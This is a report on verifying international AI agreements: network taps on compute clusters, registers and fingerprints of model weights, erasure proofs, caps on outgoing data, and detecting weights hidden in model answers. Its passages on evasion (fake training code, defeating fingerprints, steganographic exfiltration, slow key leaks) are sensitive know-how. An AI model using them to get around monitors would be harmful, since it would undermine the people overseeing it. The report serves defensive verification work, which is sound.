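Even if mismatches are rare, an honest holder will usually have some in a large sample. Suppose one honest segment in 1,000 fails to match. In 3,000 checks, an honest holder would have three failures on average, and a holder hiding a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would have about seven. A verifier who treated any failure as proof would wrongly accuse 95 percent of honest holders, so someone has to investigate each mismatch.

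### Recording what enters and leaves

Shavit's snapshots require special software on every chip, and a state may not trust a rival's chips to report honestly. A network tap avoids this by recording data on the cables instead. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how such a system might work:

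1. A splitter copies all the light passing through the fiber-optic cable that connects a group of AI chips to the outside.
2. The tap calculates hashes of the data and sends only these to the verifier.
3. The holder keeps the data, or the means to reproduce it, along with a list of the jobs it belongs to.
4. The verifier picks hashes at random and demands the matching data.
5. Computers in a sealed room inside the holder's data center re-run those jobs and check whether they were allowed.
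6. The verifier learns whether the jobs passed, but never sees the data.

At least three sets of computers do the re-running, one trusted by the holder, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They release a result only if they all agree on it.

Because the tap records everything on the cable, it can also help detect jobs that the holder left out of its log. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) explains that if the holder can match all the recorded traffic to declared jobs, the verifier can be satisfied that the cluster did nothing else. But this works only if there is no other way to get data in or out. A cheat might send a secret signal by radio or through the power lines, or have an employee carry out a disk. Cankaya's design therefore includes guards, filters and jamming equipment.

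If the chips only run finished models, the group behind each tap can be fairly small, perhaps a few hundred chips. Training needs a much larger group, possibly the whole cluster, because the chips exchange far more data than a tap can easily record.

Cankaya doubts that totals of computing work are enough for an agreement between rivals, because a total does not show what someone used a model for. If a government used an approved model to plan an influence campaign, for example, only a record of that individual job could expose it. Limits on training are easier to verify, because a prohibited run uses a lot of computing and accounting can at least restrict its size.

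### What does not exist yet

Sampling and hashing are well understood, but nobody has combined them into a working system at a large data center. Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use network taps, but no one has built the tamper-resistant version that Cankaya wants, with circuits that strip hidden messages from the traffic and contain no software to hack. Chips that record snapshots of their weights are also a proposal, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates as one to five years away.

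The biggest scientific gap is in checking the transcripts. Shavit wanted a test that would accept a true training history and make faking one too expensive, but left finding such a test as an open problem. Researchers have since found ways to fool the early tests and ways to block some of the attacks. For instance, a holder might submit "training" code that only copies finished weights hidden in the data, so that re-running it would give exactly the declared result. Baker and colleagues suggest checking that the code has the structure of genuine training, but don't claim a complete defense.

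Cryptography may eventually make the sealed rooms unnecessary. A zero-knowledge proof lets a holder show that a particular model produced a given output without revealing the weights. Cankaya cites a method that takes 803 seconds on an A100 to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, a company with 200,000 chips could use 100 of them to prove about 11,000 randomly chosen answers a day. If every proof succeeded, the verifier could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of the answers were false. For a service that handles 17 billion requests a day, up to nearly 5 million answers could still be false.

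### A holder who does not fear being caught

Random checks can deter cheating but do not physically prevent it. Shavit and Cankaya both design their systems for a "covert adversary", one that will cheat only if it can still appear to comply. A government that expects a decisive military advantage from a secret model may be willing to get caught.

Such a government could also expel the inspectors, and even checking every job wouldn't stop it. But refusing to cooperate would warn the other parties. Cankaya argues that the verifier has the advantage over everyone else, because a cheat has to get past every check and is caught by failing just one. The verifier can also use the hashes to re-examine old records with better software, so a trick that works today could still expose the holder years later.

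This argument is weaker if a holder can blame a failed check on a broken chip. Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations, ending in a finding of either technical error or cheating, but does not specify the details.

The speed of detection also matters. At full speed, 100,000 chips could perform 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in less than three hours, and even 1,000 chips would need only 12 days. A verifier who checks the logs every 90 days may therefore discover a prohibited run long after it has finished. By then, as Shavit points out, the holder could have made undetectable copies of the weights.

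## What can a register of stored model weights prove?

A finished training run produces a set of files, which the developer can list much as it lists its chips. A model with a trillion weights takes up about one terabyte at one byte per weight, or two terabytes at two bytes per weight, a common format during training. Either size fits on a portable drive.

### How many copies an honest developer has

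The American research organization RAND (2024) distinguishes five environments where developers have to protect weights: training, research, internal use, the public service, and the premises of customers that run the model themselves. Each environment has its own copies. During training, the software regularly saves a checkpoint so that a crash does not ruin months of work. Researchers fine-tune the finished model, training it a little further for a particular purpose. Engineers compress it by storing each weight in fewer bits.

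The table shows what a developer might have for one model with a trillion weights. The numbers are hypothetical, but the last row is calculated from the number of chips and their memory. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough for one compressed copy, so 100,000 of them could load 6,250 copies.

| Kind of copy | Size of each | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints, saved every six hours for 90 days | 2 TB | 360 |
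| Fine-tuned versions | 2 TB | 50 |
| Compressed versions | 1 TB | 10 |
| Backups | 2 TB | 20 |
| Copies loaded on serving machines | 1 TB | 6,250 |

The loaded copies disappear when the machines lose power, and new ones appear whenever engineers add servers, so a list of them would soon be out of date. A practical register would instead list the 440 stored copies and the machines allowed to load them.

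Even the stored copies can be hard to count. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes storage systems that keep only one copy of any part that several versions share. If the 50 fine-tuned versions differ from the original in only a few layers, the developer may store one complete model and 50 small sets of changes. The register therefore needs to define an entry, for example as any set of files from which someone could rebuild a working model.

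### How a hash identifies a file

A register can identify each entry by its hash. The standard hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Nobody has found two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. The hash does not reveal the weights, so a developer could give it to a rival government.

Large models are more convenient to hash in parts. *TAO* (2025), a system for checking the results of AI computations, hashes each array of weights together with its shape and number format. It then combines the hashes in a Merkle tree, where each hash covers the two below it, up to a single root that covers the whole model. If fine-tuning changes one layer, the root changes too, but the developer has to recalculate only the hashes above that layer.

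A hash does not show what a file contains. In ordinary cloud storage, customers calculate the hashes before uploading their data, so they know what each hash stands for. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) points out that an AI company training a model for a customer calculates the hashes itself. A developer could therefore register the hash of an old model, or of a trillion random numbers, as the hash of its newest model.

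For fine-tuning services, that paper proposes requiring the company to publish the hash of its base model before it signs a contract. Every later hash must then belong to a chain of recorded training steps that starts from the base model. For a model already in use, a verifier could load the registered file in a sealed room and check whether it reproduces answers the public service has given.

### When two files count as the same model

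Changing even one weight slightly changes the file's hash, so a verifier can't tell from different hashes whether two models are unrelated or almost the same. The verifier therefore needs a rule for when two files count as the same model.

How strict the rule should be depends on its purpose. If a regulator has approved a model after a safety test, the approval should cover only exact copies, because a little fine-tuning could undo the behavior the regulator tested. A limit on who may hold a dangerous model has to cover altered copies too, or a holder could escape it by changing one digit.

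To recognize altered copies, researchers compare the weights themselves. Each block of a typical language model has one matrix that takes data in and another that puts results out. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) multiplies the two matrices, subtracts a pattern that all trained models of this type share, and compares what remains with the result for the same block in another model. The score is 1 for identical models and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives the average scores from the paper's tests on small language models with about 30 million weights.

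| Model compared with the original | Inherited its weights? | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed to 8 or 6 bits per weight | Yes | 0.999 |
| Fine-tuned | Yes | 0.980 |
| 30 to 70 percent of weights removed | Yes | 0.937 |
| Trained independently | No | 0.003 |
| Distilled | No | 0.002 |

A distilled model is a new model trained to imitate the original's answers. It can have similar abilities but shares no weights with the original, so comparing their weights will not reveal the link. A verifier would have to detect the distillation as it happened, by monitoring the chips or the questions put to the original model.

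The method also worked on ten public models with the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2. Two of Llama 2's three descendants scored above 0.99. The third, CodeLlama, had gone through much more training and scored 0.336, while none of the seven unrelated models scored above 0.0004. Shuffling the neurons within a block, which disguises a stolen model without changing its behavior, did not affect the score. The same shuffling removed about 95 percent of the signal from a simpler comparison of raw weights.

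A determined thief could do better than shuffling. In an attack on small networks, Thakur and Khoury lowered the score to the level of unrelated models with a 1.5 percent loss in performance, and reliably below that level with a 12 percent loss. Many thieves would accept the smaller loss. The scoring method also requires both models to have the same number and width of layers, and it can't show which of two related models came first.

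A verifier may not need to read the whole file. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model, always from the same positions, and compares the sample with a library of known models. The tool found the right parent for all 13 altered models in its main test and made no false matches in 107 comparisons of unrelated models. It did not recognize a model extended from 32 layers to 48.

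Perfect scores on samples this small leave considerable room for error. If the comparisons were independent, finding 13 out of 13 altered copies would be consistent with missing up to about 21 percent of them, and finding no false matches in 107 comparisons would be consistent with a false-match rate of up to 2.8 percent. At the 2.8 percent rate, searching all of the roughly 2.9 million repositories on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, would produce about 80,000 false matches. The real rate is probably much lower, since the test deliberately included difficult cases, but nobody has measured it at this scale.

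Other tests of weight comparison had similar results. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) compared all 210 pairs of 21 public models and correctly identified every related pair. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) examined more than 110 pairs and found that earlier methods recognize models built on the same base but often fail to distinguish models of different sizes in the same series from unrelated models. That failure matters only if a rule covers a whole series instead of one model and its descendants.

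Without access to the weights, identification is much less reliable. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compared only outputs and assigned 59.5 percent of 163 models to the right family, against 18.4 percent by chance. A verifier who has the weights can also run the model and study its internal activity. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) used the internal patterns behind models' refusals and assigned all 76 altered models to the right family, but it had only six families to choose from.

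A register could store a fingerprint of this kind next to each hash. The modelDNA fingerprint takes up about 1.5 megabytes. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a fingerprint that developers would record during training, so that a verifier could later match a file to it by similarity, without needing an exact match. The verifier could then use the hash to check whether a file is an exact copy and the fingerprint to help find related files.

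Someone still has to judge the borderline cases. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between the weights of a Huawei model and those of an Alibaba model, while unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied copying, and according to Bin Adil and Aamir, no neutral party could repeat the analysis. An agreement that relied on such scores would need to set the threshold and decide who measures them before a dispute began.

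### What developers have agreed to record

The European Union already asks for a register of weights, though only an internal one. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* calls for a "secure internal registry of all devices and locations where model parameters [weights] are stored". The stated aim is accountability for every stored copy.

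The same appendix sets out custody rules. Developers should encrypt stored weights, decrypt them only for legitimate use in temporary memory, and set up alerts for copying to devices they do not manage. They should authorize each person and program that has access, and review those authorizations at least every six months.

The Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta is not on the list. The Commission's power to enforce the underlying law was due to begin on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

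Several limits make the registry less useful to an outside verifier. It covers only unreleased weights, and a model is exempt if any openly downloadable model is more capable, so older models become exempt as open ones improve. A company may replace the registry with another measure that achieves the same aim if it justifies the change to the EU's AI Office. Companies must describe their security measures to the office, but the chapter does not require them to hand over the registry itself. The chapter also does not mention hashes, and a list of devices without hashes does not show which model is on each one.

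The idea of tracking copies is older than the Code. RAND's 2024 report defined five levels of security and put monitoring copies of the weights at the second-lowest. It recommended keeping all copies on a small number of controlled systems, because many other protections depend on knowing where the weights are. Some of the experts RAND interviewed insisted that a few dozen people at most should have access, while others thought such a drastic cut unnecessary or unworkable.

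Sometimes the copies belong in more than one company's register. In October 2023, OpenAI said that it distributed unreleased weights only to its partner Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. A verifier could compare the two companies' records of each transfer, as nuclear inspectors match one site's shipments with another's receipts.

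### Reading the whole file or a sample of it

To check that a registered one-terabyte file is still there and unaltered, a verifier has to watch a trusted machine calculate the hash from the file, or ask for something that only someone with the file could supply. Asking the holder for the hash is pointless, because the holder could copy it from the register.

Cloud customers have the same problem with storage companies that might lose data and hide it. *Merkle-Tree-Based Verifiable Public Data Auditing for Cloud Object Storage Using Smart Contracts* (2026) credits Ateniese and colleagues with the standard solution, provable data possession. As *Audita* (2019) describes it, a check works like this:

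1. Before uploading a file, the customer divides it into blocks and uses a secret key to calculate a tag for each.
2. Later, the customer names some blocks at random.
3. The storage company combines those blocks and their tags into a short proof.
4. The customer checks the proof, which the company could not have produced without the blocks.

*Secure Cloud Storage Protocols with Data Dynamics Using Secure Network Coding Techniques* (2016) gives a formula for the chance of detecting a loss. It is the basic formula for missing chips, with blocks in place of chips. If 1 percent of the file is missing or corrupted, checking 460 random blocks gives a detection probability of 1 − 0.99<sup>460</sup>, or 99 percent. The size of the file hardly affects this probability. The table applies this sample to a terabyte divided into a million one-megabyte blocks.

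| Missing or altered blocks | Amount of data | Chance that 460 random blocks reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 GB | 99% |
| 1,000 | 1 GB | 37% |
| 100 | 100 MB | 4.5% |
| 1 | 1 MB | 0.05% |

A random sample of a weight file is good evidence that most of the file is there, but poor evidence that nobody has altered it. If someone changed a few layers to remove a model's safeguards, the verifier would probably need the hash of the whole file to notice.

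Hashing the whole file takes little time. A machine that reads two gigabytes a second would finish a terabyte in a little over eight minutes. The 440 stored copies in the earlier example total 870 terabytes, which would take one such machine five days and 100 machines about an hour and a quarter. A full audit of the register is therefore practical for weights on connected machines, whereas visiting 20 million chips is not. Sampling still makes sense for daily checks, for backups on disconnected drives, and for verifiers who can't bring their own equipment.

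The tags used in the cloud method are hard to apply to model weights, because the customer could calculate them from a file it once had, but the verifier of an AI company's weights never had the file. If the holder has registered a Merkle root, the verifier can instead ask for random blocks and check each one against the root, which takes only 20 additional hashes per block in a file of a million blocks. But the verifier sees every block it checks. Checking 460 a week for a year would reveal about 2.4 percent of the model, so a developer would probably want the checks to take place in a sealed room.

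### What an intact copy is worth

An overseer of AI usually worries that more copies of the weights exist than the developer admits, whereas a cloud customer worries about losing data. Finding every registered copy intact does not rule out unregistered copies.

Possession checks are more useful when the holder has a reason to destroy data. Verifiers who re-run samples of a training log need the checkpoints, and a developer who had broken the rules might want to destroy the incriminating ones. Proofs of retrievability, an extension of provable data possession, make this difficult by adding redundant data. *Efficient Proofs of Retrievability with Public Verifiability for Dynamic Cloud Storage* (2016) describes a version in which the developer could destroy one block beyond recovery only by deleting half of the blocks stored with it. Ten random checks would then reveal the loss with 99.9 percent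 probability. This method needs roughly twice as much storage, and the developer would have to store the log this way from the start.

A holder can also use one copy to pass checks on several. If the register lists identical backups in Dublin and Virginia, a machine in Dublin can pass the check for both, wherever the Virginia drive is. One remedy is to encrypt each copy with a different key and register the hash of the encrypted version, so that the copies' blocks differ. The holder could still re-encrypt the Dublin copy with the Virginia key on demand, unless the verifier allows too little time for that or visits the Virginia drive.

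On visits, the verifier can also check the custody rules by comparing the list of people who are supposed to have access with the permissions on the machine. If the limit is 30 people, the verifier can review every one. If 2,000 people have access and 20 of them should not, a random sample of about 220 gives a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of the 20. Access logs can show whether anyone else opened the files, provided nobody with control of the machine has edited them.

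If all 440 stored copies pass, the verifier knows that each is in its declared place, matches its registered hash and is accessible only to the people the rules allow. But all of this would still be true if an employee with permission to read the weights had copied them to a private drive the month before.

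## Can anyone show that no other copy of the weights exists?

If an employee secretly copied one of the 440 stored files in the earlier example, a balance like the one for nuclear material would still come to zero:

copies unaccounted for = copies registered − copies found = 440 − 440 = 0

Copying weights leaves the original untouched, so the inventory still balances after a theft. Shavit concedes that people can copy finished weights undetectably and calls preventing their spread a major challenge beyond the scope of the chip-monitoring proposal.

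A verifier therefore has to look for the extra copy itself, or for evidence that nobody could have made one.

### Searching a million drives

Suppose a verifier has a list of a million storage drives, one of which holds a hidden copy. To have a 90 percent chance of finding it, the verifier must check 90 percent of the list, or 900,000 drives, just as with a single missing chip. Inspectors looking for missing chips can use much smaller samples if they are willing to overlook a few thousand chips. Accepting a similar gap makes little sense for weights, because a thief can make a thousand copies from one overlooked copy after the inspectors leave.

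Finding nothing in a small sample is also weak evidence. The table assumes that the verifier initially sees a 50 percent chance that one of the drives holds a copy.

| Drives checked without finding a copy | Remaining chance that a copy exists |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 47% |
| 500,000 | 33% |
| 900,000 | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% |

Even the result in the last row holds only if nobody moves the file during the search. If each drive holds a terabyte and a machine reads two gigabytes a second, a hundred machines would need about two months to read all the drives. In that time, the holder could move the copy to a drive the inspectors had already checked. Inspectors would also need the key to every encrypted drive, because an encrypted copy would match neither the registered hash nor the model's fingerprint.

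The list of drives is incomplete. Drives are cheap, shops sell them to anyone, and one lying in a drawer uses no electricity and sends no messages. A copy of the weights could also be in another country.

### Proving that a device is empty

Although a verifier can't search every device, it can sometimes show that a particular one no longer holds a copy. The technique is called a proof of secure erasure. The verifier makes the device fill its whole memory with random data, which leaves no room for anything else. In the simplest version, which *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) describes, the verifier sends the random data and asks for it back. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, use a series of quick questions instead:

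1. The verifier sends as much random data as the device can store.
2. The device writes the data over everything in its memory.
3. The verifier asks for the contents of randomly chosen blocks and times each reply.
4. The device passes if every reply is correct and arrives on time.

Large models are much easier to rule out than small amounts of hidden data. Suppose a server has two terabytes of memory and its operator wants to keep a one-terabyte model. The random data filling the memory can't be compressed, so the operator has to throw half of it away. Each question then has a 50 percent chance of hitting a missing block, and ten questions have a 99.9 percent chance of exposing the cheat. If the operator hides only 20 gigabytes, or 1 percent of the memory, it takes about 230 questions to have a 90 percent chance of detecting it.

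The method assumes that the verifier knows how much memory the device has. If the operator attaches a hidden drive, the model can stay on it while the rest of the server passes the test. The device must also answer without help, since another computer could store the random data and supply the replies. Most earlier methods required the verifier to isolate the device, for example in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. Bursuc and colleagues instead rely on the time limit, which a distant helper can't meet. The time limit is less reassuring in a data center, where the helper could be in the next rack.

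Most research on these methods aims to remove malicious software from small devices such as sensors. Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, tested seven methods on three devices with between 138 and 440 kilobytes of memory. All were feasible, though the slower devices sometimes took several seconds. The methods designed to stop a device from cheating with outside help don't guarantee complete erasure. In one example with eight kilobytes of memory, 71 timed questions limited the chance that cheating would succeed to 1 in 1,000, but the guarantee covered only 90 percent of the memory. None of these methods is meant to stop a forensic laboratory from recovering traces of overwritten data.

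AI servers have millions of times more memory. Samdorey's *Memory Wipes* estimates from smaller tests that wiping one tray of Nvidia's GB200 system would take about 43 minutes without its disks, and could take more than 24 hours with 15 terabytes of disk storage included. The disks slow the wipe because the test drive, advertised as writing 4,000 megabytes a second, averaged only about 160 over a full terabyte. To avoid sending all the random data over the network, the verifier sends a short starting number from which the server calculates the rest. This calculation takes too long for a cheat to repeat within the time limit.

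All the machines have to be wiped at the same time, or an operator could move the model from one to another before the test. Network switches also have memory. The operating system and drivers need some space on each machine, which the engineers aim to keep below about one gigabyte. That is a thousandth of a one-terabyte model, but 1,000 machines with a gigabyte each could together hold the whole model.

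A verifier could use such a test when a customer's license to host a model expires, or between jobs in a monitored cluster. The test would show that the machines were empty when they passed it, but it would not rule out a copy that had already been moved elsewhere.

### What quantum deletion would add

Proving that data is gone everywhere is much harder. Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, compare encryption to locking a message in a safe. Someone who returns the safe unopened can no longer read the message, even if the key later becomes public, whereas someone who returns an encrypted file may have kept a copy. According to *Composably secure device-independent encryption with certified deletion* (2020), a deletion certificate for ordinary data can show at most that the holder deleted one copy.

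Quantum information is different because nobody can, in general, copy an unknown quantum state. Broadbent and Islam use qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, that the sender can prepare in either of two ways. Reading a qubit the wrong way gives a random result and destroys the bit it held. Some qubits hide the message and the others hold check bits, but the recipient doesn't know which are which.

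To delete the message, the recipient reads every qubit in the way that reveals the check bits. This destroys the information needed to recover the message and produces a list of results, which the sender compares with the check bits. A recipient who read the qubits the other way to keep the message would have to guess the check bits. With 20 check bits, the chance of guessing them all correctly is about one in a million.

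Later work comes closer to what an overseer would want. Kalai and Raizes (2026), in *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion*, describe how someone with an ordinary computer could store encrypted data on a quantum server, check whether it had leaked, and later have it deleted. The leak check, called a "proof of no intrusion", shows that no third party could read the data even with the decryption key, and it leaves the stored data intact. *The Entire Quantum Computer on a Classical Leash* (2026) extends the idea to decryption keys, so a server could continue using a key while proving that no intruder had kept a working copy.

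These are mathematical results, and none of them involves storing an AI model. *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (2026) notes that existing schemes are significantly inefficient. A more basic problem is that today's AI chips need the weights as ordinary numbers in ordinary memory, and anyone who can read that memory can copy them, however the stored version was protected. Kalai and Raizes also cover a type of encryption that lets computers work on data without decrypting it, which could in principle solve this problem. But no method could certify the deletion of ordinary copies that someone had already made.

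### Limiting what can leave

A verifier that can't search the outside world for copies can try to make sure that none gets out. The size of the weights helps, because a larger file takes longer to send. A one-terabyte file contains 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits, and the time needed to send it is that number divided by the connection's speed in bits per second.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to send one terabyte |
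|---|---|
| 400 gigabits per second | 20 seconds |
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 3 months |

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for hardware that physically caps the flow of data out of the area holding the weights. The cap works even if a thief has taken over every computer inside and no alarm goes off. It has to apply to the facility as a whole, because 10,000 compromised servers could each send a ten-thousandth of the weights.

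A meter that records total outgoing data also provides evidence about the past. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over its connections. Suppose a developer finishes training a model with a trillion weights, and the meters record 300 gigabytes of outgoing data over the next year. A copy compressed to four bits per weight would be 500 gigabytes, so it can't have left through the cables during that year. The verifier would still have to consider whether a smaller version would be useful to a thief.

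This comes closest to proving that no outside copy exists, but it requires unbroken records from the moment the weights were created. The meters must cover every cable, and guards must stop people from carrying out drives. Inspectors can remeasure a can of plutonium if its seal breaks, but if a meter fails for a day, measuring the weights again won't show whether someone copied them, because copying leaves the original intact.

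Public AI services also need to send out a lot of data. A provider whose customers receive a terabyte of text a day can't limit outgoing data to less than about 93 megabits per second. At that rate, a thief who replaced all the answers with pieces of the model could take the whole model in a day. Compression helps because text generally shrinks more than weights do. If the provider could compress its answers to a tenth of their size, it could lower the limit by the same factor, and the theft would take ten days. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests stricter limits for more capable models. The most capable would answer only short questions from a weaker model, which would write the full text for the customer.

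### Looking for stolen weights in ordinary answers

A thief who has taken over a server could hide pieces of the model in answers that look normal. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes detecting this by re-running a random sample of answers on a separate, trusted machine. The provider logs each question and answer, and both machines start their random choices from the same number, as in the DiFR method. The two machines should then choose almost exactly the same tokens (words or parts of words), unless the server changed some to hide data.

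Small rounding differences between machines also change a few tokens, and a thief could hide data among these harmless mismatches. Rinberg and colleagues therefore calculate the most data that could pass unflagged. They tested four public models on 500 questions each. For one with 30 billion weights, hidden data could make up less than 0.5 percent of the traffic, with a false-alarm rate below 1 percent. At a terabyte of traffic a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one.

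The trusted machine can process a finished answer in one pass instead of writing it again word by word, which uses the chips several times more efficiently. It also needs to process only a small sample of the answers. If the average answer is two kilobytes long, a terabyte a day is 500 million answers. If 1 percent of them carried hidden data, a random sample of 100,000 would include about 1,000 of those.

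Turning suspicious tokens into a reliable alarm is harder. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) found that between 41 and 87 percent of honest answers contained at least one mismatch, depending on the model. Rinberg and colleagues (2025) had not specified how to combine the evidence from many answers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested a rule that raised an alarm at the first token the 2025 method classed as dangerous. Nearly every honest series of answers set it off. The rule also missed all the leaks in the easier of two tests, where the attacker didn't know the random numbers used to generate the answers.

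The new method counts mismatches more heavily when rounding can't easily explain them, and adds up the evidence over many answers. It is designed to keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1 percent, as long as the questions and software stay similar to those used for calibration. In the easier test, it caught all 1,000 simulated leaks for each of four models, typically within 6 to 14 answers. It raised no false alarms on the honest series.

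In the harder test, the attacker knew the random numbers and leaked data very slowly. At the highest leak rates tested, between 0.03 and 0.05 bits per token, the method caught every leak from two of the models within 250 answers but almost none from the other two. At those rates, a service producing a terabyte of text a day would take roughly two to three years to leak a one-terabyte model, assuming four bytes of text per token. By then the model might be worth little. But Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues point out that small secrets could still escape. The key to an encrypted copy of the weights would be small enough to leak this way.

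Both studies deal with a thief inside an honest company. They assume that the trusted machine has not been compromised, and the 2025 method also assumes that the logs are complete and that the weights have no other way out. A verifier who suspects the company can't assume any of this. Cankaya's design for rival states, which uses network taps and guards, would require the company to show which incoming requests produced nearly all of its outgoing traffic. The unexplained traffic then sets an upper limit on how much of a model could have left.

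### Imitation and open release

Someone can get the benefits of a model without stealing its weights, for example by distilling it, which requires only the model's answers. A million answers of two kilobytes each come to two gigabytes, or 0.2 percent of the size of a one-terabyte model, so a limit on outgoing data would do little to prevent this. Re-running the model to check its answers wouldn't detect distillation either, because the original model did produce them.

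*Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation* (2026), a draft technical standard, would apply stricter release rules to information that reveals more about a model than its answers do, such as the probability of each possible word and the model's internal activity. These rules would add to other controls, including usage quotas. Such controls can slow an imitator down, but a provider can't withhold the answers that customers pay for. Someone else could therefore have a model with similar abilities even if custody of the weights is perfect.

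Once a developer publishes a model's weights, guarding the developer's own copies no longer limits who can get the model. Even if OpenAI removed gpt-oss-120B from the internet, people who had downloaded it would still have their copies. A hash would help a verifier recognize one of those copies, but nobody could list them all. Rules can restrict what people do with such a model but can't realistically restrict who has it.

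### The case for watching chips instead

A file of weights does nothing until somebody loads it onto chips, so many researchers want verification to focus on the hardware. Baker and colleagues want to verify large-scale uses, including both training a model and running it for a mass market. They argue that overseers can monitor such uses without intruding on smaller ones.

The argument is convincing for large services. Suppose the 16 H100s needed to load a one-terabyte model can serve 200 people at once. Serving a million people at once would then take 80,000 H100s, which would have cost about $2.5 billion in 2025. An unapproved service of that size would need a large data center, and its owner would have to hide the chips, the electricity use and the customers.

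But a criminal group or an intelligence agency might need only one working copy. The 16 chips running that copy would be within the limit Scher and colleagues propose for unmonitored hardware. The copy might not need data-center chips at all, because people can run models on consumer graphics cards, as Shavit notes. Shavit argues that monitoring everyone's personal computers to prevent misuse would be ethically unacceptable.

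Even on monitored chips, the verifier has to know which model is running. Kimpson's current sensor detected nearly all hidden training, but it treated answering queries as permitted work, so it would not have been designed to detect whether the answers came from a stolen model. Detecting that requires a record of each job, and as *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out, such records do not cover data centers outside the scheme.

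Monitoring chips is therefore a good way to limit how widely people use a copied model, but a poor way to stop a small group from using it. For the most dangerous models, Shavit would instead regulate whether and how developers train them. That would not remove copies of models that already exist.

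## Which approach makes owners answer for what they hold?

To make an owner answer for a missing chip, someone has to discover that it is missing, identify the responsible owner, establish a breach and impose a penalty that outweighs the owner's gain. Owners who expect all of this to happen have good reason not to cheat.

### When cheating stops paying

Game theorists study this contest with a model called the inspection game. In its simplest form, a cheat keeps the gain from cheating but pays a penalty if inspectors detect it. A holder who cares only about the average result will comply if

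detection probability × penalty > gain

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, applies this to public transport in Munich. If the fine for traveling without a ticket is 20 times the fare, checking more than 5 percent of passengers at random makes fare-dodging more expensive on average than buying a ticket. The checks have to be random, however. In 1997, Munich's inspectors collected only about half of what they cost, and Avenhaus suspects this was partly because regular fare-dodgers recognized them in time.

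The maximum fine for violating US export controls is twice the value of the illegal transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher, according to *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (2026) by Peters, who heads enforcement at the Bureau of Industry and Security. Suppose a company secretly resells 10,000 of the world's 20 million chips. The 10,000 chips cost $300 million, and the company makes a profit of $60 million. The maximum fine is $600 million, so a detection probability just above 10 percent is enough to deter the company. About 210 random checks would reach that probability. The table shows how these figures change with the profit.

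| Profit, as a share of the chips' cost | Detection probability needed | Random checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 210 |
| 50% | 25% | 580 |
| 100% | 50% | 1,400 |
| 200% | Not achievable | No number is enough |

In the last row, the profit equals the maximum fine, so the company loses nothing by cheating even if it is certain to be caught. Peters considers the current limits too low to deter violations. The calculation leaves out prison sentences and lost business, which may worry executives more than a fine. But it also assumes that BIS can collect the money, which it can't do if the seller is a shell company that dissolves after the sale.

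Now suppose a government diverts the same number of chips to train a secret model. It values the model at $100 billion and expects sanctions to cost it $20 billion if caught. The 210 checks that deter the company have a 10 percent chance of catching the government. Even if detection would end the project, cheating is worth $88 billion on average (90 percent of $100 billion, minus 10 percent of $20 billion). To deter this government, the verifier needs a detection probability above 83 percent, which takes about 3,600 checks.

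That assumes the inspectors find a missing chip before the training run ends. If they find it afterwards, the government keeps an advantage worth $100 billion and pays $20 billion, so even a full census would not deter it. A verifier can only guess at such values, since governments do not publish what a military lead is worth to them.

### When bigger fines do not reduce cheating

The formula suggests that a regulator can make up for a small number of inspections with larger fines. The classic version of the inspection game leads to a stranger result, in which the size of the fine has no effect on how many people cheat. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, explain why. The inspector in the model also weighs costs and benefits:

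share of holders who cheat = cost of an inspection / inspector's reward for catching a cheat

If a visit costs $3,000 and catching a cheater is worth $300,000 to the agency, visits pay off only when more than 1 percent of holders cheat. Below that level the agency stops visiting, and cheating rises again. Doubling the fine lets the agency make half as many visits, but the share of holders who cheat stays at 1 percent.

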